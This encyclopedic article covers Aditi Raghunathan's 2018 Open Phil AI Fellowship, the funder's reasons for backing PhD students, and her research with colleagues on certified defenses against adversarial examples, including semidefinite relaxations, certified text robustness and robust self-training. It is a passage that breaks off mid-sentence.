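# Aditi Raghunathan's 2018 Open Phil AI Fellowship and research on certified robustness

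## The 2018 fellowship: what was awarded and what it was for

Aditi Raghunathan is a computer scientist on the faculty of Carnegie Mellon University who studies how to make machine learning systems reliable. In May 2018, as a second-year PhD student at Stanford University advised by Percy Liang, Raghunathan became one of the first seven Open Phil AI Fellows. The fellowship came from Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco funder whose causes include reducing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The funder made all the fellowship awards under that name and is now called Coefficient Giving. At the time of the award, Raghunathan was working on certified defenses, which are ways of training a classifier, such as a program that labels images, so that a mathematical proof can rule out a whole family of attacks on it.

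### The award and its terms

More than 180 students applied for the first class, and fewer than 4% were accepted. According to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), the funder looked for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning, and an interest in making AI's long-term, large-scale effects a central focus of research. The first three criteria would suit almost any doctoral award. The fourth was specific to this fellowship, and it required only an interest, not a project. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, was the grant investigator, the staff member who examines the case for a grant and writes it up for an internal decision. Raghunathan's stated aim in the announcement was to make machine learning "provably reliable and fair, especially in the presence of adversaries". The other six fellows worked on subjects as different as poker-playing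 programs and how people learn language.

Open Philanthropy first put the cost of the class at about $1,135,000 over five years, and later listed $1,245,000. The earlier figure still appears in Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class* (2018), the record of a foundation to which Open Philanthropy recommends grants. It is consistent with the "about $1.1 million" in the University of Oxford's *DPhil student Ruth Fong selected as AI Fellow*, a notice about another member of the class. Open Philanthropy called its total an estimate because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain, and a revision of those costs is the most likely reason for the $110,000 increase. The later total averages about $178,000 per fellow, but no figure for Raghunathan alone has been found.

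The average is a poor guide to any one award, as the fellowship's terms show. Calls for applications that closed in October 2019, 2020 and 2021 all offered a $40,000 stipend, tuition and fees, and $10,000 for research costs such as travel and equipment each year. Two university listings for graduate students, Rutgers GradFund's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* and UCSB GradPost, describe the funding as lasting through the fifth year of the PhD. The 2021 call, which Bergal (2021) posted to a mailing list for women in machine learning as *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, added the possibility of renewal after that. It is unconfirmed whether the call for the 2018 class had the same terms. If it did, Raghunathan, with three years of a five-year PhD left, would have been due about $150,000 plus tuition, while a student just starting out, as one of the seven was, would have been due $250,000 plus tuition.

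Open Philanthropy gave fellows a "broad mandate" rather than requiring a particular piece of research. They were to work out which kinds of research were likely to be most valuable, share ideas with like-minded students and professors, and then act in whatever way they thought most likely to improve the outcome of progress in AI. Open Philanthropy also wanted a community "with a culture of trust, debate, excitement, and intellectual excellence", and planned gatherings once or twice a year where fellows could learn about each other's work and meet other researchers.

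Coefficient Giving's *AI Fellowship*, a program page from 2021 or later, describes this freedom in more detail. Fellows could move their funding to another research group or university, or defer it during an internship, and the funder claimed no rights over their results. Applicants sent a two-page statement of their research interests, but fellows could change topic within AI at any time. The funder told applicants that it often learned more from their motivations and reasoning than from their immediate plans. An applicant could therefore succeed either by proposing work the funder thought directly valuable or by reasoning carefully about how the work related to the risks. The page is firm evidence only for how the program worked by the time it was written, though the broad mandate goes back to the first class.

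### Why fund PhD students

Dewey had explained the thinking behind the fellowship about a year earlier, in a talk to an audience from the effective altruism community, who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Dewey (2017) started with "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact at least comparable to that of the Industrial or Agricultural Revolution, and put the chance of it by 2036 at more than 10%. Open Philanthropy had first given this estimate in 2016, looking twenty years ahead, and Dewey kept the 2036 date so that the forecast would not move forward a year with every talk.

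Dewey then compared two worlds. In one, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, and few people have spent their careers on its long-run consequences. In the other, such people have existed for a while, work in established fields and criticize each other's work. Dewey thought good outcomes were a lot more likely in the second world. Open Philanthropy planned to bring about that world through field building, which means paying for people, posts and meetings so that a research field grows, rather than buying a particular result.

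Strategic risks and misalignment risks from AI needed separate fields. Strategic risks come from how governments and companies react to the prospect of very powerful AI, for instance by racing each other to build it. Dewey admitted that Open Philanthropy did not really know how to build a field for these risks, since no academic discipline already had people with the right mix of skills. Misalignment risks come from AI systems that do not reliably do what their operators want. The people to work on these risks were already in university machine learning departments, and philanthropists could fund them directly.

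A research field needs professors willing to host students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can meet. Until then, Open Philanthropy had supported students mostly through their professors, as it did with a 2017 grant to Liang's group. The fellowship would fund students directly. Dewey expected much of the best research to come from PhD students who had started thinking about these problems early and had time to explore a wide variety of them. Open Philanthropy had never run such a program, and Dewey called it experimental.

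Dewey responded to the concern that a PhD might be too slow if transformative AI could come within twenty years. He said that finding students who already had most of the necessary skills was among the best ways to get experts quickly. Raghunathan's timeline fits this reasonably well, since a student in the second year in 2018 would finish the fifth in 2021, fifteen years before 2036.

Dewey also addressed some researchers' view that the problems of alignment would be solved along the way as engineers made AI systems useful. Others thought the problems urgent and largely unsolved, and most fell somewhere in between. Dewey answered that little would be lost by building a field for problems that turned out to be easy. That is fair, but the field could also fail by growing while its members worked on the wrong things. Because nobody can rerun history to see which grants improved the long-term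 future, Dewey proposed that Open Philanthropy judge its grants by how the fields grew in size and quality. This measure would not reveal that failure, because size is easier to count than quality and a large field may still be working on the wrong problems. Dewey acknowledged that growth might not be the right strategy, but defended it as something the funder could at least measure.

Dewey named two research priorities within misalignment. Reward learning is the attempt to have AI systems learn goals that people cannot easily write down. Reliability is the attempt to make systems behave well in situations unlike the ones they trained on. Dewey illustrated unreliability with a picture of a panda altered to make an AI system misjudge it. Such pictures, then a "really hot topic" in machine learning, were also the subject of Raghunathan's research. Dewey cautioned that this fragility was "not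 a full picture" of misalignment, only a simple example. The designers wanted the network to label images as people do, but it was not very hard to find an image on which it did something else entirely.

### Adversarial examples and certified defenses

The doctored panda is an adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately made small changes to so that a model gets it wrong. Suppose a neural network correctly labels a photograph as a panda. An attacker makes some pixels slightly lighter and others slightly darker, following a pattern worked out from the network itself. The photograph looks the same to a person, but the network now labels it as some other animal.

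Changes that small can matter because there are so many of them. A simple model might decide between "panda" and another label by multiplying each of 10,000 pixel values, all between 0 and 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and adding up the results. A positive total means "panda". If an attacker shifts every pixel by 0.02, downward where the weight is positive and upward where it is negative, each shift lowers the total by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 2. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02. Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to the image they often behave enough like a single sum for the same attack to work.

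To study such attacks exactly, researchers have to say what the attacker may do. The usual rule is a perturbation limit, written ε (the Greek letter epsilon), which is the most by which the attacker may change each input feature, such as each pixel. If the original image has pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on, the attacker may submit any image x′ for which

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

Mathematicians call this set of allowed images an ℓ∞ ball (read "L-infinity ball") around the original, although it is shaped like a box. Such a rule is an example of a threat model, a formal assumption about an attacker's abilities and goals. Coefficient Giving uses the idea to explain what ordinary testing misses, since such testing amounts to facing an "attacker" who has no particular aim and can only draw samples from a fixed source. Adversarial examples assume a much stronger attacker.

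Defenses against this opponent kept failing, largely because of how researchers tested them. The natural test is to run the best known attacks against a new defense and see whether any succeed. But an attack is a search through the box, which is too large to search completely. Even if the attacker can only leave each pixel of a 28-by-28 gray image alone or move it one step up or down, there are 3⁷⁸⁴ possible images, a number with 375 digits. Attacks therefore need something to guide the search, chiefly the gradient, which measures how the model's error would respond to a small change in each pixel. A defense can make this guidance unreliable without removing the adversarial examples. Existing attacks then find nothing, and the defense looks strong until someone who knows how it works designs a search that gets around it. One such search is enough to break the defense.

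A certificate is a computed proof that no attack within the perturbation limit can change the model's answer on a given input. It avoids the contest between attacks and defenses because it covers every image within that limit without searching for attacks, including images that attacks not yet invented would find. A defense that has only survived known attacks, however many, provides no such guarantee.

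The proof covers only one input and one value of ε, and an attacker who tilts the photograph may produce an image outside the box. The proof may also be hard to find. A network can be safe on an image but too complicated for anyone to prove it in a reasonable time, so the lack of a certificate does not mean that an attack exists. A certified defense therefore trains a model both to be robust and to make certificates for it possible to find.

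Coefficient Giving lists adversarial examples and verification (proving that a system has stated properties) as sample topics under reliability, and notes that verification can give more comprehensive guarantees than testing. That list was written after Raghunathan's selection, so it can't establish what the selectors thought of certified defenses in 2018. Dewey's talk is better evidence because he named reliability as a priority in it before the first class of fellows existed.

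### The later classes and the pause

Open Philanthropy named four more classes, one each spring. The numbers of fellows and applicants come from its announcements, including *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) and the 2020 announcement, and the sums come from its grants list.

| Class | Fellows | Estimated total | Applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 7 | $1,245,000 | more than 180 |
| 2019 | 8 | $2,325,000 | more than 175 |
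| 2020 | 10 | $2,300,000 | more than 380 |
| 2021 | 4 (five named) | $1,000,000 | 397 |
| 2022 | 11 | $1,840,000 | not given |

The five sums total about $8.7 million. The 2021 figure is doubtful because Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2021 Class* (2021) gives the number of fellows as four but describes five. Good Ventures lists five fellows and $1,300,000 for the same class, which better matches the number of fellows described and would bring the program's total to about $9 million.

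The cost per fellow varied from about $291,000 in 2019 to about $167,000 in 2022. Years of study left and local tuition could explain much of the difference. In 2022, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that funds research on existential risk, also paid half the cost of five of the eleven fellows, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2022 Class* (2022). The 2022 announcement kept the broad mandate and still mentioned community, but it dropped the sentence about regular gatherings.

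Applications roughly doubled between the first class and the fourth. Dewey had hoped to track this kind of growth, but it is weak evidence about the field, since a generous stipend open to students in any country would draw more applicants each year just because more people had heard of it.

Over time, the funder narrowed its description of what it wanted. In the 2020 call, as UCSB GradPost reproduced it, the funder welcomed students interested in any AI research topic and wrote of raising the odds of good outcomes. On a later page, Coefficient Giving asks for research that makes advanced AI less likely to cause a global catastrophe.

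The funder lists no class after 2022. Coefficient Giving describes the fellowship as "on pause until further notice" and gives no reason. By 2023 the AI Fellowship was also missing from Open Philanthropy's list of programs open to applications, but the list did include career development funding, which could pay for graduate study.

The funder did explain why it closed a different program, a two-year award for people early in their careers. According to *The Century Fellowship*, Coefficient Giving had come to prefer shorter grants, or grants for specific activities, in almost all cases, so a separate program was a poor use of staff time. The AI Fellowship offered five years of support with no set project, so the same reasoning may have counted against it, but the funder has not said so. The Future of Life Institute, which co-funded the 2022 class, will take no applications to its own program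 in the fall of 2026 while it reassesses the program's direction (*Fellowships*).

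## How the 2018 certificates prove that no attack can succeed

Raghunathan developed two kinds of certificate in 2018 with Liang and Jacob Steinhardt, another graduate student at Stanford. In January, *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* presented a method for two-layer neural networks, along with a way to train such networks so that the method works well on them. In November, after the fellowship award, *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* presented a method that handles any number of layers and can prove much more about a given network, but takes far longer per image.

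### Lower and upper bounds

A standard test of a defense is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. It starts from a random image inside the box of allowed images and shifts every pixel in the direction that raises the network's error. It then moves any pixel that has left the box back to the edge, and repeats. If PGD fools a classifier on 15 of 100 test images, the worst-case error is at least 15%, and may be higher because PGD can miss adversarial examples. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) measured how much PGD misses by using a solver that can determine exactly whether each image has an adversarial example. On one network with a perturbation limit of ε = 0.4, PGD succeeded on 39.22% of the images, but the true worst-case error was 48.98%.

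A certificate needs a number that the worst case cannot exceed. Finding the exact worst case in the box is usually too hard, so a relaxation maximizes over a larger set that contains the box and has a simpler shape. Because the larger set includes every point in the box, its maximum is at least as large as the maximum over the box. If even this maximum is too small to change the network's answer, no attack within the limit can change it.

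Adversarial training adjusts a network to reduce the error that an attack finds. That error is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, so a network can do well on it just because the attack works badly on that network. A loose upper bound makes a network look worse than it is, so training to minimize the bound tends to move away from networks where it is loose. Raghunathan and colleagues therefore wanted an upper bound that took little enough compute to minimize during training.

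### From a linear classifier to a semidefinite program

Take one wrong label and the right one, and let f(x) be the network's score for the wrong label minus its score for the right one. An attack succeeds if it makes f positive. For a linear classifier, f(x) is a weighted sum of the pixels with weights w₁, w₂ and so on. Changing pixel i by at most ε changes f by at most ε|wᵢ|, so the worst case is exactly

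f(x) + ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ = |w₁| + |w₂| + …

In the earlier example of 10,000 weights of size 0.01 and shifts of 0.02, the second term is 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is how far the attack moved the total.

A neural network has no single set of weights like this. The nearest equivalent is the gradient of f, which differs from image to image. The gradient at the original image is enough to build a quick attack but not to prove safety. Some earlier defenses made the gradient small at the training images, but f then curved sharply very close to those images, and stronger attacks succeeded there.

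Raghunathan and colleagues used the largest gradient anywhere in the box instead. On the straight line from x to an attacked image x′, the change in f is the accumulated effect of the gradients along the way, and every point on that line is inside the box. It follows that

f(x′) ≤ f(x) + ε × (the largest value of ‖∇f‖₁ in the box).

This maximum is still too hard to compute in general, but a two-layer network has a useful structure. Each of its hidden units takes a weighted sum of the pixels and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule with the name ReLU. The network then adds up these outputs with a second set of weights. A unit is therefore either on, with slope 1, or off, with slope 0, and the gradient depends on the image only through which units are on. The authors allowed every pattern of slopes between 0 and 1, including patterns that no image in the box could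 produce. If Wⱼᵢ is the weight from pixel i to unit j, and vⱼ is the weight of unit j in f, the gradient norm is at most the maximum of

Σᵢ Σⱼ tᵢ Wⱼᵢ vⱼ sⱼ, with each slope sⱼ between 0 and 1 and each tᵢ between −1 and 1.

The tᵢ supply the signs that turn a sum into a sum of absolute values. The result is a quadratic program, a problem whose objective contains products of two unknowns. With 500 hidden units, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ on-off patterns to consider. The problem resembles MAXCUT, the task of dividing the points of a graph into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between them. No known method solves every large case of MAXCUT efficiently, but Goemans and Williamson showed in 1995 that a semidefinite program, or SDP, approximates it well.

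The same approach works here. After rescaling the slopes to run from −1 to 1, put all the unknowns and a constant 1 into one list y. For a 28-by-28 image and 500 hidden units, the list has 784 + 500 + 1 = 1,285 entries. The objective is a weighted sum of products yᵢyⱼ, so replace each product with an entry Pᵢⱼ of a matrix P. A matrix that really came from such a list would have a special form (rank one), and requiring that form is what makes the problem hard. The SDP drops it. It keeps only the rules that the diagonal entries of P are at most 1 and that P is positive semidefinite, which means that its entries are the dot products of some set of vectors. Every genuine solution still satisfies these rules, so the maximum cannot fall. The relaxed problem is also convex, so a solver can't get stuck on a local peak below the true maximum. The final bound is

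f(x′) ≤ f(x) + (ε/4) × max ⟨M, P⟩,

where the matrix M contains the network's weights, and ⟨M, P⟩ means multiplying matching entries of the two matrices and adding up the results.

M does not depend on the image, so one SDP per pair of labels covers every image. Ten digits make 45 pairs, and each SDP took about 10 minutes, so a whole network took around 8 hours. Certifying an image then only required checking that the correct label's score exceeded each other label's score by more than the second term for that pair. The drawback is that this term is the same for all images, even those around which the gradient is small.

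### Training with the certificate

Solving SDPs at every step of training would take far too long. The authors avoided this with duality, which turns the maximum over P into a minimum over a list of new numbers c:

max ⟨M, P⟩ = min over c of [ D × λ⁺(M − diag(c)) + Σᵢ max(cᵢ, 0) ].

D is the size of the matrix, here 1,285, and diag(c) is a matrix with c on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. λ⁺ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if that eigenvalue is negative. The largest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix A, such as this one, is the highest value of Σ Aᵢⱼyᵢyⱼ when the squares of the yᵢ add up to 1.

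Any choice of c, even a poor one, gives a valid upper bound. This is because ⟨M, P⟩ equals ⟨M − diag(c), P⟩ plus Σ cᵢPᵢᵢ, and each term can be bounded. The first term is at most λ⁺ times the sum of P's diagonal entries, and that sum is at most D. The second is at most Σ max(cᵢ, 0), because each diagonal entry is between 0 and 1.

Training can therefore adjust c and the network's weights together to reduce both the ordinary classification error and the bound. Fast standard methods compute the eigenvalue, and the authors saved more time by updating only 9 of the 45 label pairs at each step. The values of c at the end of training gave certificates nearly as good as those from solving the SDPs in full.

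Raghunathan and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a network with 500 hidden units and ε = 0.1, a tenth of the range from black to white. The network misclassified 4.2% of the unaltered test images. PGD raised the error to about 15%, and the certified error was 35%. So for roughly 20% of the images, PGD found no successful attack, but the method could not rule one out.

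The guarantee was modest but real, since PGD alone raised error above 35% on comparable networks trained with simpler penalties on large weights. But the certificate was much less informative for networks trained in other ways. An adversarially trained network of the same size had a PGD error of 11%, yet its certified error was far higher. Either such networks had weaknesses that PGD missed, or the bound was too loose to show how robust they were.

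The bound was loose even on the network trained for it. Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact solver on that network and lowered the certified error to 30.81%, although the solver reached its 20-minute limit on many images. The November method later lowered the certified error much further.

### The linear programming alternative

Eric Wong and Zico Kolter were working on the same problem at Carnegie Mellon. Their paper, *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*, came out in November 2017, shortly after an early version of the Stanford paper. They used a linear program (LP), a problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The LP replaces the bent graph of each hidden unit with a triangle that contains it. Wong and Kolter made training practical by computing a bound on the LP's answer with a backward pass through the network, rather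 than solving the LP itself.

Wong and Kolter's method, unlike the January one, already worked on deeper networks. They trained a convolutional network, a type well suited to images, with a certified error of 5.82% on MNIST at the same ε of 0.1. Tjeng and colleagues later found that the network's exact worst-case error was 4.38%, so the certified bound was fairly close to it.

Much of the gap between 35% and 5.82% came from the better type of network. For a fairer comparison, Wong and Kolter supplied a two-layer network the same size as the Stanford one. Its certified error under the LP was 26%, still better than 35%, although PGD attacks succeeded against it more often (22% against 15%). Each method certified almost nothing on the other's network. The LP left 99% of the images uncertified on the Stanford network, and the January SDP left 93% uncertified on Wong and Kolter's. Raghunathan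 and colleagues called the two approaches comparable and complementary. That is fair for the two-layer networks, but the LP was clearly ahead as a practical defense because it could use better networks.

Its lead soon grew when Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) cut the certified error on MNIST to 3.1% in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*. They also made the computation needed for training grow linearly, rather than quadratically, with the number of hidden units.

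### A relaxation for any number of layers

The November paper dropped the gradient and described the network's calculations directly. Suppose a ReLU unit has input a and output z, so that z = max(a, 0). The authors replaced this rule with three conditions:

z(z − a) = 0, z ≥ a, z ≥ 0.

The equation forces z to be either 0 or a, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. The limits on each pixel can also be written as a quadratic condition. For example, if a pixel x must lie between −1 and 1, then x² ≤ 1. The whole attack problem now consists of linear and quadratic expressions, and replacing products with matrix entries, as before, turns it into an SDP. For a deeper network, the authors wrote these conditions for every layer.

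The relaxation is easier to picture with vectors. Each unknown number becomes a vector, and the constant 1 becomes a vector e of length 1. The part of a vector that lies along e is the value of the unknown. In a genuine solution, all the vectors lie along e. The relaxation also lets them point in other directions, and any looseness comes from this extra freedom.

A small example from the paper shows the advantage over an LP. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1 (so ε = 1), and maximize

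max(x₁ + x₂, 0) + max(x₁ − x₂, 0).

If both units are on, the total is 2x₁, and if only one is on, it is x₁ + |x₂| or less. The true maximum is therefore 2.

The crudest relaxation, interval arithmetic, tracks only the range of each quantity. Each unit's input lies between −2 and 2, so each output is at most 2 and the bound is 4.

The LP does better because it caps each unit's output at the straight line that joins the ends of its graph, which gives z ≤ (a + 2)/2. Adding the two limits gives x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The LP reaches 3 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, where it allows each unit an output of 1.5 instead of the correct 1.

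In the SDP, the condition z(z − a) = 0 means that the vector z is perpendicular to z − a. This places z on a sphere that has a as its diameter, so the part of z along e is at most half of a's own part along e plus half of a's length. For the two units together, the limit is

(the part of x₁ along e) + ½(|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|),

where the bars stand for the lengths of vectors. The first term is at most 1. The two lengths are the diagonals of a parallelogram with sides x₁ and x₂, neither longer than 1, so their squares add up to at most 4. The lengths themselves then add up to at most 2√2, and the bound is 1 + √2, or about 2.41. The SDP reaches this value when x₁ equals e and x₂ is perpendicular to it. If both diagonals could have their full length of 2 at once, the bound would be 3, the same as the LP's. They cannot, because lengthening one shortens the other. The LP has no constraint that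 links the units in this way.

This advantage grows with the size of the network. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for a layer with n inputs, n units and random weights of +1 or −1, the LP bound is at least n²/2, while the SDP bound almost certainly grows no faster than n√n. But for a single unit, the LP is at least as tight as the SDP.

### Results and cost

The authors tested the new SDP on three MNIST networks that had not been trained with it in mind, using 1,000 random test images and ε = 0.1.

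| Network | PGD error | Certified error: November SDP | Certified error: LP | Certified error: January SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, trained with the January SDP | 15% | 20% | 97% | 35% |
| Two layers, trained with Wong and Kolter's LP | 18% | 20% | 22% | 93% |
| Four layers, adversarially trained | 9% | 18% | 100% | does not apply |

The new SDP lowered the certified error of the January network from 35% to 20% without changing the network, so most of the earlier gap between the certified error and the error under PGD came from a loose proof. The new SDP also did slightly better than the LP on the network that Wong and Kolter had trained for the LP.

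The four-layer network is the most important case because its training included no certificate. The LP certified none of the images, while the SDP certified 82%. The LP is tight only when the attacker can switch few units on or off. On a typical image, 20% of the hidden units could switch in Wong and Kolter's network, compared with 75% in the January network.

A gap of 9 percentage points remained on the four-layer network. Some of it may reflect attacks that PGD missed, since PGD came much closer to succeeding on the uncertified images than on the certified ones. The rest comes from looseness in the SDP, which is not surprising in a network this deep. *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, 2020) studies a modified version of the attack problem and proves that this kind of SDP is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions.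 It is usually loose with several hidden layers. Raghunathan and her coauthors also had to add limits on the values inside the network, computed by interval arithmetic. Without these limits, the certified error was above 90%.

The SDP took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with about 5 minutes for the LP. Unlike the January SDP, it must be solved separately for each image, so 1,000 images would take about 17 days on that machine. Raghunathan and colleagues used it only to check networks that were already trained, and they noted that existing solvers could not handle the SDPs for large convolutional networks. The computation such methods need grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. They were still impractical above about 10,000 units when Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed a hybrid that needs less computation in *SDP-CROWN*.

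A tighter relaxation is not necessarily better for training. The leading methods for certified training now rely on interval arithmetic (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*), even though it gave the loosest bound in the two-unit example. One explanation is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth and so harder to minimize. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024, *CTBENCH*) reached a certified error of about 1.5% on MNIST at ε = 0.1 with a method that combines interval arithmetic and PGD. They also used a convolutional network and a much more precise method for the final certificates, so the improvement since 2018 does not come from interval arithmetic alone.

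## Robustness research after 2018 and the limits of certification

The 2018 certificates worked on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Over the next two years, Raghunathan helped extend certificates to text, find out why robust models make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and make the SDP work on larger networks. Four papers from this period list the Open Phil AI Fellowship and a Google fellowship as sources of support for Raghunathan. These papers mostly report accuracy rather than error. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly and with a certificate, so it equals 100% minus the certified error.

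### Certificates for text

Because words can't be altered slightly the way pixels can, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let the attacker replace every word of a text with a similar one. Each word had at most eight substitutes, chosen by a similarity measure that separates words with opposite meanings, and a language model removed those that did not fit the sentence. Even with these limits, the median film review in their tests had 10³¹ possible versions.

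The simple defense of treating all similar words as the same word fails because long chains of similar words can connect words with opposite meanings. In a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 would merge into one group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

Jia and colleagues used interval arithmetic, the crudest relaxation. A network represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers. They took the smallest box containing the vectors of a word and its substitutes, then calculated the range of every later quantity in the network from the ranges before it. Training reduced both the ordinary error and the worst error that these ranges allowed. It also adjusted the vectors so that similar words fit into a smaller box. Without this adjustment, certified accuracy did not exceed 52.2%.

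The best model classified film reviews as positive or negative with 75.0% accuracy under attack and a certified accuracy of 74.2%, so a loose relaxation can give nearly exact answers on a network trained for it. The same type of network had 7.9% accuracy under attack after ordinary training and 35.2% after training on random substitutions. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the attack took more than three hours. But accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 81%, and the guarantee did not cover paraphrases or added or deleted words.

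*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) used a technique called randomized smoothing to obtain certificates for BERT, a much larger language model. The model classifies many randomly altered copies of a text, and the most common answer becomes the prediction. If that answer leads by a large enough margin, no allowed substitution can change the prediction. The proof uses only the model's answers, so it applies to networks of any size or structure.

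### More data, without labels

Robust models seem to need far more training data than ordinary ones. In a simple model where the two classes are overlapping clouds of points in d dimensions, if n₀ labeled examples are enough to train a reasonably accurate classifier, a robust one needs roughly ε²√(d/n₀) times as many, where ε is the largest change an attacker can make to each coordinate. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that these extra examples do not need labels. A robust model has to give the same answer for all inputs near a given one, and it can learn to do this without being told the right answer.

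Robust self-training has three steps. An ordinary model first learns from the labeled data. It then labels a large collection of unlabeled inputs, with some mistakes. Finally, a second model is trained for robustness on both sets.

Carmon and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, by adding 500,000 unlabeled images to the usual 50,000 labeled ones. At ε = 8/255, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for a leading method without the extra images. Accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 84.9% to 89.7%. On photographs of house numbers, adding 531,000 unlabeled images raised accuracy under attack from 75.3% to 86.0%. Adding the same images with their true labels raised it to 86.4%, so nearly all of the benefit came from the images themselves. Uesato and colleagues independently reached a similar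 conclusion in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019).

These results show robustness to known attacks but don't prove robustness to others. To get certificates, Carmon and colleagues used randomized smoothing and reached 63.8% certified accuracy at ε = 2/255, compared with 58.6% without the extra images. Unlike the 2018 guarantees, this one applies to the vote over noisy copies of an image rather than to a single run of the network. It also allows a 1-in-1,000 chance of error for each certificate, because it relies on a sample of 10,000 copies.

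### How correct data can make a model worse

Adversarial training also lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs, from 95.2% to 87.3% on CIFAR-10. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had proved that such a loss is unavoidable in a simple setting where no classifier can be both robust and accurate.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, doubted that this explained the loss of accuracy on real images. People recognize both the original photograph and the slightly altered one, so a classifier that is robust and accurate must exist. The loss also shrank as the number of training images grew, which points to a shortage of data. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that images of different classes in standard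 datasets are far enough apart for one classifier to be both robust and accurate. They attributed the tradeoff to training methods that fail to find one.

Raghunathan and colleagues showed that extra training data can do harm even when every label is correct. Their simplest example is a linear regression with three features and one training example. Suppose the true rule is

y = 2x₁ + 0x₂ + 2x₃,

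and the learner sees the input (0, 0, 1) with the correct answer, 2. Many rules fit this example. The learner takes the one whose squared weights have the smallest sum, which is a common simplified model of how large networks settle on one of the many rules that fit their data. This gives the weights (0, 0, 2).

Adding a perturbed copy of the example, (1, 1, 0), for which the correct answer is also 2, means the first two weights must add up to 2. The smallest such pair is 1 and 1. This moves the first weight toward its true value of 2 but the second away from its true value of 0.

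The effect on ordinary test error depends on how large the two features usually are. If the features are uncorrelated, the average squared error is

λ₁ × (error in the first weight)² + λ₂ × (error in the second weight)²,

where λ₁ and λ₂ are the average squares of x₁ and x₂. The third weight is already correct. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 9, the error is 1 × 2² + 9 × 0² = 4 before the learner sees the perturbed copy, and 1 × 1² + 9 × 1² = 10 afterward. More generally, if the true weights θ₁ and θ₂ have a positive sum, the copy does harm exactly when

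λ₂(θ₁ − 3θ₂) > λ₁(3θ₁ − θ₂).

This happens when the copy puts weight on a feature that is usually large but is only weakly related to the right answer. If both features are equally large on average, the copy never does harm.

Robust self-training removes the problem by changing how the learner chooses among the rules that fit. The second model must still output 2 on the labeled example, and its output must stay the same whenever an input shifts by (1, 1, −1), the change that turned the example into its copy. These conditions make the third weight 2 and require the first two, w₁ and w₂, to add up to 2. Among the rules that meet them, the learner now takes the one whose outputs on the unlabeled inputs are closest to the first model's, rather than the one with the smallest weights. The average squared difference between the two models' outputs is w₁² + 9w₂², which is smallest when w₁ = 1.8 and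 w₂ = 0.2.

| Training | Weights | Ordinary test error | Change in answer when the input shifts by (1, 1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One labeled example | (0, 0, 2) | 4 | −2 |
| With the perturbed copy | (1, 1, 2) | 10 | 0 |
| Robust self-training | (1.8, 0.2, 2) | 0.4 | 0 |

In the unlabeled inputs, x₂ is usually large, so any weight on it would change many answers. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabeled data, robust self-training never has a higher ordinary error than the first model. Its error under perturbation is also no higher than its ordinary error.

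The theorem does not cover neural networks, where the method recovered only part of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it raised an adversarially trained network's accuracy on unaltered images from 87.3% to 91.8%, making up a little over half of the drop from 95.2%. Accuracy under attack rose from 45.8% to 58.5%. Raghunathan and colleagues left open whether enough unlabeled data would close the remaining gap.

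### Larger networks

The November 2018 SDP could certify networks that had not been trained for certification, but standard solvers needed memory that grew with the fourth power of the number of units. A network with 10,000 units would have needed about 10 petabytes. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) reduced the memory to an amount proportional to the number of units. Raghunathan was one of the paper's five joint first authors.

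Their method, like the January 2018 training method, used the dual form of the SDP, so the solver can stop early and still have a proof. Each step requires an eigenvector of a huge matrix. A standard algorithm finds it by repeatedly multiplying the matrix by a vector, so the computer never has to store the matrix. Each multiplication takes about as much computation as a few forward and backward passes through the network. Only the final certificate uses an exact eigenvalue calculation.

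On the four-layer network from 2018, certified accuracy rose from 82% to 91%, mainly because the new method started from tighter limits on the values inside the network. It also worked on convolutional networks that were far too large for the old solver:

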